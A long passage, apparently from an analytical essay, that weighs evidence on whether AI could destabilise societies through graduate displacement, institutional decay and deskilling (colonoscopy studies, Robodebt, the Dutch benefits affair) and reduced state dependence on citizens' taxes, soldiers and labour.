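Timothy Heath, a defence researcher at the RAND Corporation, takes the argument further in *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (Small Wars Journal, 2025). He defines artificial general intelligence as AI at least as versatile and reliable as human intelligence. He argues that if it replaced large numbers of professionals, they would turn against the leaders who had backed it and find followers among the many Americans whose living standards had stagnated for decades. A government that tried to suppress them could set off a civil war. Heath thinks democracies may be especially vulnerable because they are less willing than autocracies to purge or repress ambitious rivals.

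He sees no easy remedy. The government could guarantee everyone food, housing and health care, but the rich have usually blocked the necessary taxes. It could restrict access to higher education, as China has done, but parents would resist. It could create jobs for surplus graduates, but that would be expensive and would encourage more people to compete for those jobs. Rival groups might also decide that control of the state is worth fighting for.

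Some of Heath's evidence is weak. He cites an underemployment rate of more than 50 percent among American graduates ten years after college. But if underemployment is no more common than it was three decades ago, it can't explain why politics has become less stable. He also repeats an estimate by Turchin and Goldstone that about 75 percent of past societies in this position suffered a civil war, a revolution or some other political collapse. If researchers found those societies by looking for crises, the estimate leaves out societies that had surplus elites but no crisis. One source of pressure is also easing, because the number of Americans in their twenties peaked in the late 2010s. Turchin acknowledges this, though he doesn't consider age the main cause of instability.

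The formulas in the 2013 paper are also poorly suited to the threat that Turchin and Heath describe. They count only government jobs as elite positions, so the term for elite positions would not change if a law firm replaced all its junior staff with AI. In the formulas, falling wages also reduce the pressure from elites at first. With half the population in work, a drop in the relative wage from 1 to 0.8 cuts *EMP* by a sixth, because more income is left for the elite to share. If AI companies' owners took all of that gain while lawyers lost their incomes, the average elite income would not show the lawyers' loss. Using the index to track the effects of AI would require a separate measure of elite jobs in private firms.

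### What the employment figures show

Mounk's figures describe the job market of about 2024, and newer studies are less reassuring about young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France (2026) reports in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but total employment in those occupations has not discernibly fallen.

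A small reduction in jobs can cause a large reduction in hiring. Suppose a firm employs 100 lawyers and five leave each year, so it normally hires five. If AI lets the firm manage with 98, it hires only three that year. The number of lawyers has fallen by 2 percent, which is hard to detect, but hiring has fallen by 40 percent. The early stages of displacement would therefore look like the French pattern.

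An ordinary slowdown looks the same, since firms usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. Head Topics reports in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. A general slowdown can't by itself explain the American gap between more and less exposed jobs. But technology and consulting firms hired too many graduates during the pandemic, as Mounk notes, and have since become more selective, which could explain some of the gap.

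The studies count workers by age and occupation, so they only loosely test a theory about elites. Many of the jobs exposed to AI are clerical, and some of the young people who would have taken them may have found equally good work elsewhere. In some countries, AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a professional career, but the evidence so far supports only this first step in Turchin's and Heath's argument. The figures do not show the mass displacement of professionals that Heath's scenario requires. Following the same young people for five years or more would help to show whether they had lost those careers or only started them late.

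### Protest as a threat or a safeguard

Frustrated graduates can do a state great harm, as the Taiping Rebellion showed. They may also be best able to defend popular control, because they can read a budget, sue a ministry, draft a bill and run a campaign. Lincoln and Gandhi were lawyers, and Turchin cites the Progressive Era and the New Deal as times when Americans achieved reform lawfully.

The theory's tests don't distinguish between these possibilities. The 2020 retrospective counts peaceful demonstrations against government policy as instability. In the late 1960s, most American unrest was violent, but after 2010 peaceful demonstrations were five times as common as riots. Much of the predicted "instability" was therefore people trying to change what their institutions did. A government that used AI surveillance to stop all protest would look more stable by this measure, even though its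 people had lost control over it.

Restricting higher education or placating graduates with state jobs, as Heath proposes, might reduce the risk of civil war, but it would also weaken a group that could resist the kind of disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Graduates won't necessarily act in everyone else's interest. Lawyers, for example, could campaign for a ban on legal advice from AI, which would protect their incomes but make it harder for people who can't afford a lawyer to bring a case. The effect of graduates' anger on popular control would depend on whether they demanded a say for the public or only their old jobs back.

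### Whether the disappointed keep their leverage

Turchin uses horses to illustrate the importance of power. Between 1900 and 1960, cars and tractors reduced the number of horses in the United States from 21 million to 3 million. There was no unrest, because horses had no means of resisting. He expects graduates to be different because their skills and connections help them organise.

But AI might take away some of that power along with their jobs. The Qing government needed contributions from merchants to defeat the Taiping. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government that relied on AI instead of people would have less reason to look after them.

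The risk also depends on who loses their job. Heath warns in Small Wars Journal that elites are dangerous because they have access to the army, the government and the economy. A senior official who fears dismissal can leak a document or refuse an order, but a 23-year-old whom no ministry has ever hired cannot. If AI mainly closes off entry-level jobs, as the American and French figures suggest, it will produce many disappointed people with little inside access, while insiders will be the last to lose their positions.

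Young graduates would still be numerous and able to vote, and AI could help them write leaflets, organise meetings and file lawsuits. They would probably have most influence early on, while governments and firms still depended heavily on people. The unrest that Turchin and Heath predict would be plausible if AI displaced graduates quickly during that period, but with slower displacement they might lose their leverage before enough of them were angry to use it.

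A calm decade could therefore mean either that graduates had found other good work or that they had given up on protests that no longer achieved anything. Researchers could tell the difference by checking whether demonstrations, lawsuits and elections still changed what governments did.

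## Institutional decay and the use of AI inside institutions

Lawsuits and elections can change what a government does only while courts and public offices still work. Institutions decay when they become rigid, come under the control of insiders, or lose the skills and norms they depend on. Scholars had explained this decay in several ways before offices began using chatbots. Two law professors now argue that AI will cause it in nearly every institution that adopts AI.

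### Demands, interest groups and rigid rules

In *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that institutions decay when demands on them grow faster than they can adapt. People who move to cities and learn to read start to want more from government. If the economy doesn't provide it and they can't get ahead by their own efforts, they turn to politics. Huntington summed up the result as a ratio:

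$$\text{political instability} = \frac{\text{political participation}}{\text{political institutionalisation}}$$

Institutionalisation here means how adaptable, complex, independent and united a country's political organisations are. Nobody can measure the two parts of the ratio in the same units, so the ratio is shorthand for the argument.

Pakistan illustrates this well. It and India both became independent in 1947. India's Congress Party had by then been settling disputes among its members for more than sixty years, while Pakistan's Muslim League relied heavily on its leader, Muhammad Ali Jinnah, who died in 1948. Pakistan went through seven prime ministers in eleven years before the army took over.

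Huntington was interested mainly in capacity. He thought the most important difference between countries was "not their form of government but their degree of government", and he grouped the Soviet Union with Britain and the United States as countries whose governments actually governed. His account of decay covers an office swamped by AI-written appeals, but not an efficient office that ignores the public.

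In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the economist Mancur Olson blamed stability for national decline. He argued that small groups with a shared interest organise slowly but rarely disband, so a country at peace accumulates them. An industry that earns 1 percent of a country's income bears only about 1 percent of any loss it causes to the whole economy, so it can profit from a subsidy that costs the country nearly 100 times what the industry gains. Taxpayers seldom organise against such subsidies because each can leave the work to others.

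Olson's main case was Britain, which grew slowly after 1945. West Germany and Japan grew fast, and he thought this was because dictatorship and defeat had destroyed most of their interest groups. But both countries also had war damage to repair and American technology to copy, which would have produced rapid growth anyway. AI could weaken Olson's mechanism by making it easier for taxpayers to organise, or strengthen it if a few AI suppliers gained a stake in every office that depended on them.

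Francis Fukuyama argued in *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014) that institutions decay both because people keep following rules after circumstances have changed and because well-connected insiders bend institutions to serve themselves and their allies. One of his cases is the United States Forest Service, which began as a model of expert administration. After fires burned about three million acres in 1910, it made firefighting its main task. Ecologists later found that many forests need small fires, because dead wood otherwise builds up until a fire is too large to stop. The Service was slow to change course, partly because people had built homes near the forests and wanted protection.

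An AI system trained on an office's past decisions could keep applying outdated rules in the same way. Replacing a model might be easier than changing the habits of thousands of foresters, but someone would first have to notice that the rules were outdated.

### Leaders who abandon the rules

In *Moral Collapse and State Failure* (2020), Blanton, Feinman and colleagues trace some of the worst breakdowns to leaders who abandoned the norms that had made people trust the government. They scored 30 premodern states on public goods such as roads and granaries, on how well officials heard complaints and punished corruption, and on limits on rulers' power. The top quarter averaged 83 percent of the possible score for limits on rulers, while the rest averaged 48 percent. Few of these states held elections, but some of their people evidently had more influence than studies of collapse usually assume.

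Well-governed states kept their main policies for 166 years on average, compared with 152 years for more authoritarian states, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But when well-governed states collapsed, most broke down across their whole territory, and population and farm output fell too, while the authoritarian states mostly suffered minor losses. Blanton and colleagues suggest that good government had linked people through roads, markets and mixed cities, and that these links failed when the state collapsed. The comparison of major and minor collapses rests on only 19 states, so reclassifying a few of them could change the result.

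Venice is one of their four detailed cases. The republic forbade its elected head of state, the doge, to engage in trade, barred his family from official ties with the pope, and removed doges who broke the rules. In the 1620s the sons of Doge Giovanni Corner went into forbidden businesses, and one became a bishop. The Council of Ten should have acted but did little, even after a relative of the doge tried to murder one of his critics. The city's Great Council then gave the Ten more power.

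The republic survived for another 170 years, during which it lost much of its trade to Atlantic ports. The Ming emperors of China, another of the four cases, began neglecting their duties in the fifteenth century, but the dynasty lasted until 1644. When a cause takes two centuries to work, historians can hardly separate its effects from those of everything else that happened. Blanton and colleagues also call the leaders' change of conduct inexplicable, so they give no cause for the first step in the process.

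### Kemp on extraction by elites

Luke Kemp, of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, doubts that most states ever earned their people's trust. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), he describes large states as hierarchies that elites built by force to take grain, labour and land from everyone else. The more the elites take, he argues, the more they fight over it, and the poorer and sicker everyone else becomes. Extraction weakens the state until a plague, war or change in climate brings it down.

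Kemp draws on two databases, Seshat and Mortality of States, that cover hundreds of fallen regimes. Ed Simon, reviewing the book in *The New York Times*, contrasted this breadth with the handful of examples in Diamond's earlier work. *The Irish Times* called the book "powerful if uneven". However, finding inequality before many collapses is weak evidence that it caused them, because nearly every large premodern state was very unequal for most of its existence. A better test would be whether the more unequal states fell sooner.

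Kemp argues that collapse left many people better off, citing evidence that people in Rome's former provinces grew taller after the empire fell. They had escaped Roman taxes, but there were also fewer of them, so each had more land. These gains also don't account for the people who died in the breakdown. Blanton's results suggest that commoners may have gained when an exploitative state fell but lost heavily when a useful one did. Those results give less support to Kemp's view that democratic societies last longer.

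He expects a modern collapse to be far worse, because states now have nuclear weapons and most people can't grow their own food. In a 2025 interview with *The Guardian*, he grouped AI with nuclear weapons and climate change as dangers that a few rich and secretive organisations produce. His remedies, citizens' assemblies and wealth taxes, therefore target the people who control the technology.

### Hartzog and Silbey's argument

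Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, blame the technology itself. They are law professors at Boston University, and by an institution they mean the shared norms of a field such as law or medicine, which courts and hospitals put into practice. Their argument has six steps:

1. Institutions survive by adapting to change while people continue to accept their authority.
2. This takes experts who pass on what they know, decisions that people can question, and colleagues who respect one another's roles.
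3. AI erodes expertise, because people stop practising the tasks they hand over.
4. AI short-circuits decisions, because it hides moral choices inside a system and removes the people who might have objected.
5. AI isolates people, because they deal with machines instead of each other.
6. Institutions that use AI therefore become rigid, lose their legitimacy and fail.

On expertise, Hartzog and Silbey argue that using AI harms an institution whether the AI is right or wrong. If it is right, new staff no longer learn the work from the people they replace, and if it is wrong, someone has to find and repair the damage. They cite reports by US Food and Drug Administration employees that the agency's AI system, Elsa, made up studies.

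To show how AI short-circuits decisions, they imagine a taxpayer who is billed $100,000 after the tax authority's new AI finds unpaid tax. Nobody can tell her how the system reached that figure, so she can't show where it went wrong. They add that an AI system has no reason to defy its superiors the way the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did when he chose not to report a missile warning that turned out to be false. Current AI models do refuse some instructions, but their developers largely decide which ones.

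The evidence for isolation is thin. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey in which 42 percent of workers who had received careless AI-written material from colleagues then considered the sender less trustworthy. The survey measured annoyance with colleagues and doesn't show that any organisation worked less well as a result.

They also say that AI can only look backwards and rarely produces original ideas. That claim is out of date, and the argument doesn't depend on it. An office could lose its expertise by relying on a highly capable AI system as easily as by relying on a mediocre one, and would probably lose it faster.

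The sixth step claims too much. Hartzog and Silbey discuss a proposal by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson to use AI only where named people remain answerable, staff can check the system, and the system doesn't undermine the office's purpose. Hartzog and Silbey reply that the pressure to save time and money will wear down any such rules. But that pressure varies between institutions, and courts have adopted AI slowly. Their reply supports a warning about careless adoption much better than it supports their claim of a "death sentence".

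### Perlman's response

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, argues that Hartzog and Silbey implicitly compare AI with ideal institutions, when real courts, universities and newspapers often fall well short (the abstract of his response appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*). Someone who can't afford a lawyer, for example, has to choose between flawed help from AI and no help at all.

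His objection is fair, and it changes how to test each premise. Showing that an AI system makes unexplained decisions isn't enough if the officials it replaced didn't explain theirs either. But the objection is weaker against the claim about expertise, because that claim is about change over time, and even an office that starts out mediocre can get worse.

Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell in April 2026, thinks the decline began before AI. He points to 2020, when *The New York Times* parted with its opinion editor after a revolt by reporters who had no authority over his pages. He calls AI "an accelerant, poured over a house that's already on fire". If he is right, removing AI from an institution would slow its decay but not stop it.

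The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises Hartzog and Silbey's paper but thinks its criticism applies only to current generative AI, which produces text and images. The paper, however, explicitly includes older systems that predict behaviour or make decisions automatically, which have the longest record in government.

### Evidence on lost skill

The most direct evidence that AI can erode expertise comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. The centres then randomly assigned patients to examinations with or without AI.

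The researchers compared 795 examinations from before the change with 648 unaided examinations from after it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The fall was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates, according to The Hospitalist, and the researchers took this to suggest that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. But centres with unusually high rates in one period tend to have lower rates in the next by chance alone.

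Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI might have influenced the result. The centres' workload is an obvious candidate, because total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it before. This suggests the patients or the working conditions had changed as well as the doctors' skill.

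*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the percentage of examinations in which they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
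|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant lasting change in either group. Six of the 13 doctors ended with lower rates than they started with, and five ended with higher ones. Some of the less experienced doctors performed only a few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a moderate loss.

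The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after people stop using AI. If so, an office that took work back from AI could regain its skills, but one whose AI failed for an afternoon might not have time to.

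Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the wider medical evidence. Of the nine studies behind his main findings, only the Polish study tested retained skill, and he treats its result as a hypothesis to test further. He also reports that wrong advice from an AI model misled even doctors who had been trained in how such systems work. In another trial, doctors scored 76 percent on diagnosis with access to GPT-4, now an old model, and 74 percent without it. The model alone scored 92 percent. Putting a person in charge of an AI system therefore doesn't guarantee that the person will reject its errors or accept its good advice.

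Surveys provide little evidence that using AI erodes people's abilities. Hartzog and Silbey cite one in which people who use generative AI at work reported putting less effort into critical thinking, but people may put less effort into a task they could still do well.

### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits affair

The claim that automation cuts decision-making short has better support, though most of the evidence concerns software much simpler than today's AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had claimed too much in benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported.

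Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and correctly reported no income while on benefits in the second half. Averaging her income over the year made it look as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while she was on benefits. The government then demanded repayment unless she could prove otherwise, sometimes with years-old payslips. Before the scheme, officials had usually checked such discrepancies themselves.

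A royal commission later called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging had no basis in law. From 2017 members of an appeals tribunal ruled against individual debts, but the department neither challenged those rulings in court nor changed its method. The department did not stop relying on averages until November 2019, when it faced a Federal Court case and conceded in it that the debt was unlawful. In 2020 the government agreed to repay A$721 million.

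In the Netherlands, the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and often ordered them to repay everything they had received. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose which applications officials should examine, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch. According to Amnesty International, the officials who examined an application did not learn why the model had scored it as risky.

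Hartzog and Silbey mention the case in a footnote that attributes false accusations against 30,000 parents to AI but leaves out much of what people did. Officials treated small mistakes as fraud, and until 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted that parents who had made a minor error should repay the full amount. If the model had chosen families at random, the injustice would have been spread more evenly, but parents would still have been punished this way for small mistakes.

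Both affairs support the claim that automation can leave a decision with no one who will take responsibility for it, and they show that this doesn't require advanced AI. Robodebt's arithmetic was easy to explain, but explaining it didn't help the people in debt until a court was about to rule on it.

### What carries over to public offices today

The medical studies concern a narrow skill that doctors practise many times a week, and they have a clear measure of success because a laboratory can confirm whether a growth was an adenoma. A benefits officer weighs incomplete documents and may never learn that a decision was wrong unless the claimant appeals. A benefits office could therefore lose skill for longer before anyone noticed. Skill might also decline more slowly there, since knowing the law is different from spotting a shape on a screen.

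Current AI would be less likely to make Robodebt's particular mistake, because it can read payslips and ask a claimant about missing months. But a court could find Robodebt's flaw by reading a single rule, and a large model contains no such rule. An AI system can also explain a decision fluently in a way that doesn't match how it reached the decision. The organisations' behaviour in both scandals carries over most clearly to AI. Managers wanted savings, the software let them pursue far more people than their staff could have investigated, and complaints went to officials who had reasons not to listen.

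### Taking work back from AI

Sahoo argues that an institution that loses too much human capacity will not rebuild it. In his account, repeated crises use up the institution's money and drive away its analysts. Once human capacity falls below a threshold, rebuilding it would mean taking money from urgent problems and from AI systems that already do the work. A rational institution would never choose this, so the loss becomes permanent.

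A simple calculation shows when this could happen. Suppose that an office has *H*<sub>0</sub> people who can do the work without AI, that each can train *k* new people a year, and that a share *q* leave each year. After *t* years, the office has

$$H = H_0\,(1 + k - q)^t$$

skilled people. If each person trains a newcomer every two years and a tenth of the staff leave annually, the number grows by 40 percent a year. An office that needs 200 people would then take about four years to recover from 50, and about nine years from 10. These numbers are invented, but they show that a small remnant can be enough.

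Recovery fails if *k* is smaller than *q*, because people then leave faster than they can train replacements. That could produce the threshold Sahoo describes. If court challenges and breakdowns took up all the time of ten people, an office with only ten would have nobody free to teach. It could still hire from other offices or private firms, or bring people out of retirement. It would be unable to recover only if the skill had disappeared everywhere, which is more likely for knowledge of one country's benefit rules than for accounting. AI might also teach newcomers, though only people who already knew the work could be sure that it taught them correctly.

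The office would also need to keep handling cases during the recovery. If the AI is still available, it can handle most of them while people relearn the job on a growing share. If a supplier has gone bankrupt or a court has banned the system, the office has to rebuild its staff and work through its backlog at the same time. Recovery may also be impractical if AI has let the number of cases or rules grow beyond what people could handle, as in the earlier example of a society that expanded because AI made complexity easier to manage.

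The Norwegian doctors' experience suggests that trained people can give up AI without lasting harm. But all of them had performed at least 100 examinations before the trial, so their experience provides no evidence about people who learn a job entirely with AI. In twenty years, such people could make up most of an office's staff.

Sahoo's argument depends more on who makes the decisions than on skill. Australia's welfare department had strong incentives to keep Robodebt running, but outside pressure ended it. After journalists and members of parliament exposed what the Dutch tax office had done, the office had to start reviewing parents' cases by hand, which took years. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021, although the prime minister's party came first in the election two months later. An office that won't invest in recovering its skills is therefore beyond help only if courts,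 legislatures and the press have also lost the ability to make it do so.

A public office could check whether it was losing the ability to work without AI by having staff decide a random sample of cases without it every year. If the hours or errors rose sharply from one year to the next, the office would find out while it still had people who could train others.

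## What happens when states depend less on their people

Robodebt and the Dutch benefits affair ended because courts, legislators and journalists could still force a government to back down. Some political scientists think that governments submit to such pressure only while they need something from their people. Applied to AI, the argument has four steps:

1. Rulers grant rights and services because they need people to pay taxes, fight and work.
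2. AI could meet all three needs instead.
3. Formal rights, such as the right to vote, don't last once rulers stop needing the people who hold them.
4. People would therefore lose control of their governments, even if elections continued.

Much of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario depends on this argument, but they cover its history in only a few paragraphs. Historians and political scientists have tested most of the argument, though rarely with AI in mind.

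### Rulers who lived on taxes

In 2008, Blanton and Fargher published the widest test of the first step, which they also report in *Collective Action in the Evolution of Pre-Modern States* (2009). They sorted 30 premodern states by source of revenue, using the sample that *Moral Collapse and State Failure* also draws on. Fourteen states lived mainly on what Blanton and Fargher call external revenue, such as the ruler's own estates, plunder, slave labour or control of foreign trade. The other 16 got about half or more of their revenue from the taxes and labour that ordinary households owed.

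| | Possible scores | Average with mainly external revenue | Average with half or more from taxpayers | Correlation with revenue source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, such as roads and famine relief | 10–30 | 13.2 | 20.1 | 0.79 |
| Fair administration, such as appeals and salaried officials | 5–15 | 8.0 | 11.0 | 0.61 |
| Limits on the ruler | 6–18 | 8.7 | 11.4 | 0.44 |

Based on squared correlations, the source of revenue accounts for about 62 percent of the variation in public goods but only about 19 percent in limits on rulers. Rulers who needed taxpayers usually built roads and stored grain for them, but many still faced few limits on their power. Tibet relied on taxes, and its rulers got the lowest possible score for limits. Lamu, a trading town on the East African coast, relied on external revenue and provided hardly any public goods, yet it limited its rulers as much as Ming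 China did.

Seven of the 16 states drew on taxpayers and external sources about equally. They limited their rulers slightly more than the nine that relied mainly on taxpayers, averaging 12.0 against 11.0 in the published scores. The groups are too small for the difference to mean much, but there is no sign here that rulers escape their limits as soon as states depend less on taxpayers.

The comparison looks at each state in a single period, and Blanton and Fargher-Navarro (2024) accept in *Collective action, premodern good government* that it doesn't trace sequences of events. It therefore can't show whether rulers provided services in order to get taxes or people paid willingly because they already had services and a say. They also found that the more autocratic states faced more rebellions and power struggles, so rulers who didn't need taxpayers' consent still had to worry about angering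 them.

### Soldiers, votes and taxes on the rich

Conscription is a sharper test because a government's need for soldiers can change within months. In *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) studied countries where some men still lacked the vote, using records that start in 1817. Without conscription, the probability that such a country would extend the vote to more men in a given year was about 1.5 percent, whether or not it was at war. With conscription in peacetime, it was 2.3 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When conscripts were fighting a war, it was 11.9 percent.

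*War and endogenous democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) argues that states extended the vote to conscripts because conscripts fight well only if they have something to gain. Another possible explanation is that governments feared a revolt by armed men returning home. Reforms should then have come just after wars and gone further than the vote, but Ingesson and colleagues found no such pattern. They also found that conscription had no effect on women's suffrage; states hardly ever conscripted women.

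The bargain was narrow, however. Conscription did not make a country more likely to become a democracy or protect existing democracies from coups. The new German Empire gave the vote to all men over 25 in 1871, just after its war with France, but the emperor still chose the chancellor. The estimates are based on only 47 extensions of the vote.

Other scholars put more weight on fear of revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that elites extended the vote to prevent one. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, find that European suffrage reforms between 1820 and 1938 fit this account, with some evidence that war also prompted them. In *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), Przeworski concludes that the poor gained the vote by fighting for it. Elites who fear revolution still depend on how people behave, and AI policing might remove that dependence too.

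Treisman examined every transition to democracy since 1800 for *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) and concluded that deliberate choice helps to explain at most about a third. In the rest, rulers were trying to prevent democracy and brought it about by mistake. A bargain over taxes or soldiers can explain only some of the deliberate cases, so the first step describes a minority of transitions. AI could still make transitions rarer if it gives autocrats better information and more obedient police, because they might then make fewer mistakes.

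War also changed who paid for government. In countries that mobilised for the First World War, the average top rate of income tax rose from 4 percent in 1913 to 63 percent in 1920, compared with a rise from 10 to 17 percent in countries that did not. Hemel's *Taxation as Compensation* takes these figures from a book by Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage. In *Taxing the Rich* (2015), which covers 20 countries over two centuries, Scheve and Stasavage estimate that mass mobilisation raised top rates by 15 to 17 percentage points, while giving all men the vote did not raise them. Their earlier paper, *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), found the same pattern for inheritance tax.

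Mobilising for war seems to have raised top tax rates more in countries with competitive elections. In one of Scheve and Stasavage's models, it raised the top rate by about 24 percentage points in those countries and by about 1 point in others. Their other model gives a smaller and less certain gap. People apparently got more in return for their service where elections already gave them a way to demand it.

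Scheve and Stasavage think voters found it unfair that the poor risked their lives while the rich kept their money. Hemel suspects that bargaining power explains more of the rise in taxes on the rich, because governments needed soldiers and most of them came from ordinary families. Dorr and Shin (2021) support him in *War, inequality, and taxation*, finding that mass war raised these taxes only where elites lacked the resources to stop it. *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* finds that the rise was also much smaller where war had destroyed factories and other capital. Those governments needed investors to rebuild, so the rich had bargaining power too.

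### Workers after the Black Death

The plague that reached Europe and the Middle East in 1347 killed between a third and a half of the people in many regions. Landowners everywhere were suddenly short of workers. The survivors did not gain everywhere, so being needed was not enough to guarantee gains.

England's Parliament passed the Statute of Labourers in 1351 to hold wages at their level before the Black Death, but employers broke the law to get workers. By the mid-1400s a labourer's wage bought roughly twice as much, and serfdom had nearly disappeared by 1500.

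In eastern Europe, landowners and rulers tied peasants down instead. Polish law restricted peasants' right to leave their villages in 1496 and required at least one day of unpaid work a week from 1520. Russia bound its peasants to the land permanently in 1649. The economist Evsey Domar argued in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) that scarce labour could itself lead to serfdom, because landowners with plenty of land and few workers had the most to gain by stopping them from leaving. The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that western peasants escaped serfdom because their villages were better organised to resist.

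In Egypt the landholders were army officers who lived in Cairo and held their estates only temporarily. Stuart Borsch, in *The Black Death in Egypt and England* (2005), argues that they demanded more from the surviving peasants and let the irrigation system decay, so harvests shrank. Workers in the cities may have done better, since Şevket Pamuk and Maya Shatzmiller found in 2014 that the plague raised unskilled wages there.

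Workers can become more valuable and still gain nothing. Suppose a peasant's work is worth *V* to a landowner, and the peasant could get *u* by leaving, after allowing for the risk of capture. The landowner has to let him keep at least *u* and can take the remaining *V* − *u*. Now suppose the plague raises *V* from 10 sacks of grain to 15, and the next village offers 12. If running away is safe, the peasant can insist on 12. If the risk of capture is as bad as losing 8 sacks, leaving is worth only 4 to him, and the landowner can take 11.

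Eastern Europe is a loose comparison because landowners there tightened serfdom more than a century after the plague, partly to grow grain for export to the west. The present-day Gulf is a closer one, since foreigners do about nine in ten jobs in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates but neither state gives them a vote.

Being needed does not by itself guarantee people anything. The argument about AI depends on a different claim, that people can't keep their rights unless they are needed. The plague doesn't test this claim, because every ruler in 1350 still needed peasants.

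### Governments that live on oil

Oil comes closer to a test because it brings in money without much work from citizens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that the more a country relied on oil exports, the less democratic it tended to be. He suggested three reasons. Governments with oil can keep taxes low and spend generously, so people demand less of them. They can also afford more police and soldiers. And because oil makes a country rich without factories and offices, fewer people get the education and specialised jobs that help them organise.

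In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the view that oil and mineral wealth makes countries less democratic. Countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in far more than oil, so Haber and Menaldo tracked individual countries over time, in some cases from 1800. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as their income from oil and minerals grew, and some became more democratic.

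Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed these data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil began to hold back democracy around 1980. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the oil fields and took that profit for themselves. This reconciles much of the evidence, because governments could not rely on profits that went to foreign companies.

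AI profits may be just as unevenly spread. A country whose workers lose their jobs to foreign software could lose its income tax revenue and have nothing to replace it. Its government would be poor, and its institutions might stop working. Only governments that could tax AI companies, or owned them, would be in the position of an oil state after 1980.

Norway is the usual example of a democracy that survived oil. Its parliament had controlled the government since 1884, and all adults had the vote by 1913, long before companies found large reserves in 1969. The state puts its oil revenue into a fund and normally spends only about 3 percent of the fund's value a year. Norway supports the idea that strong institutions can withstand a windfall if they are in place before it arrives. But Norwegians still pay high taxes on their wages and spending, and they staff every ministry and army unit. Their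 government chose to keep depending on them, so Norway can't show what happens when that dependence ends.

The oil monarchies show that people can lack control without being poor. Saudi Arabia and Oman provide their citizens with free health care and many well-paid jobs. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) is therefore wrong to group them with Venezuela as countries where most people live in abject poverty. But Saudis cannot vote out their rulers, who use oil money to buy loyalty. Governments could use revenue from AI in the same way.

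Even so, oil replaces only tax revenue. Oil states still rely on people to guard the palace and run the ministries, and those people can refuse. A state that also used AI for those jobs would depend less on its people than any oil monarchy does.

### How much governments still rely on work

Employee pay and benefits make up roughly half of American gross domestic income, down from about 58 percent around 1970. Most of the decline came before modern AI.

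Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share at around 60 percent and describe it as stable for over a century. Their broader measure also counts part of what self-employed people earn, so the ten-point gap between the two figures doesn't indicate a sudden drop. The International Labour Organization put the global share at just over 52 percent in 2024, about 1.6 points lower than in 2004.

Governments depend heavily on taxing income from work. Individual income and payroll taxes supplied about 84 percent of American federal revenue in fiscal year 2025, and corporate income tax about 9 percent. The first figure somewhat overstates the reliance on work, because part of the individual income tax falls on investment income. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue. Taxes on consumption bring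 in nearly a third, and people pay much of that out of their wages.

Irwin and colleagues quote a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government could raise by taxing work:

$$\frac{\text{labour tax revenue}}{\text{GDP}} = \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

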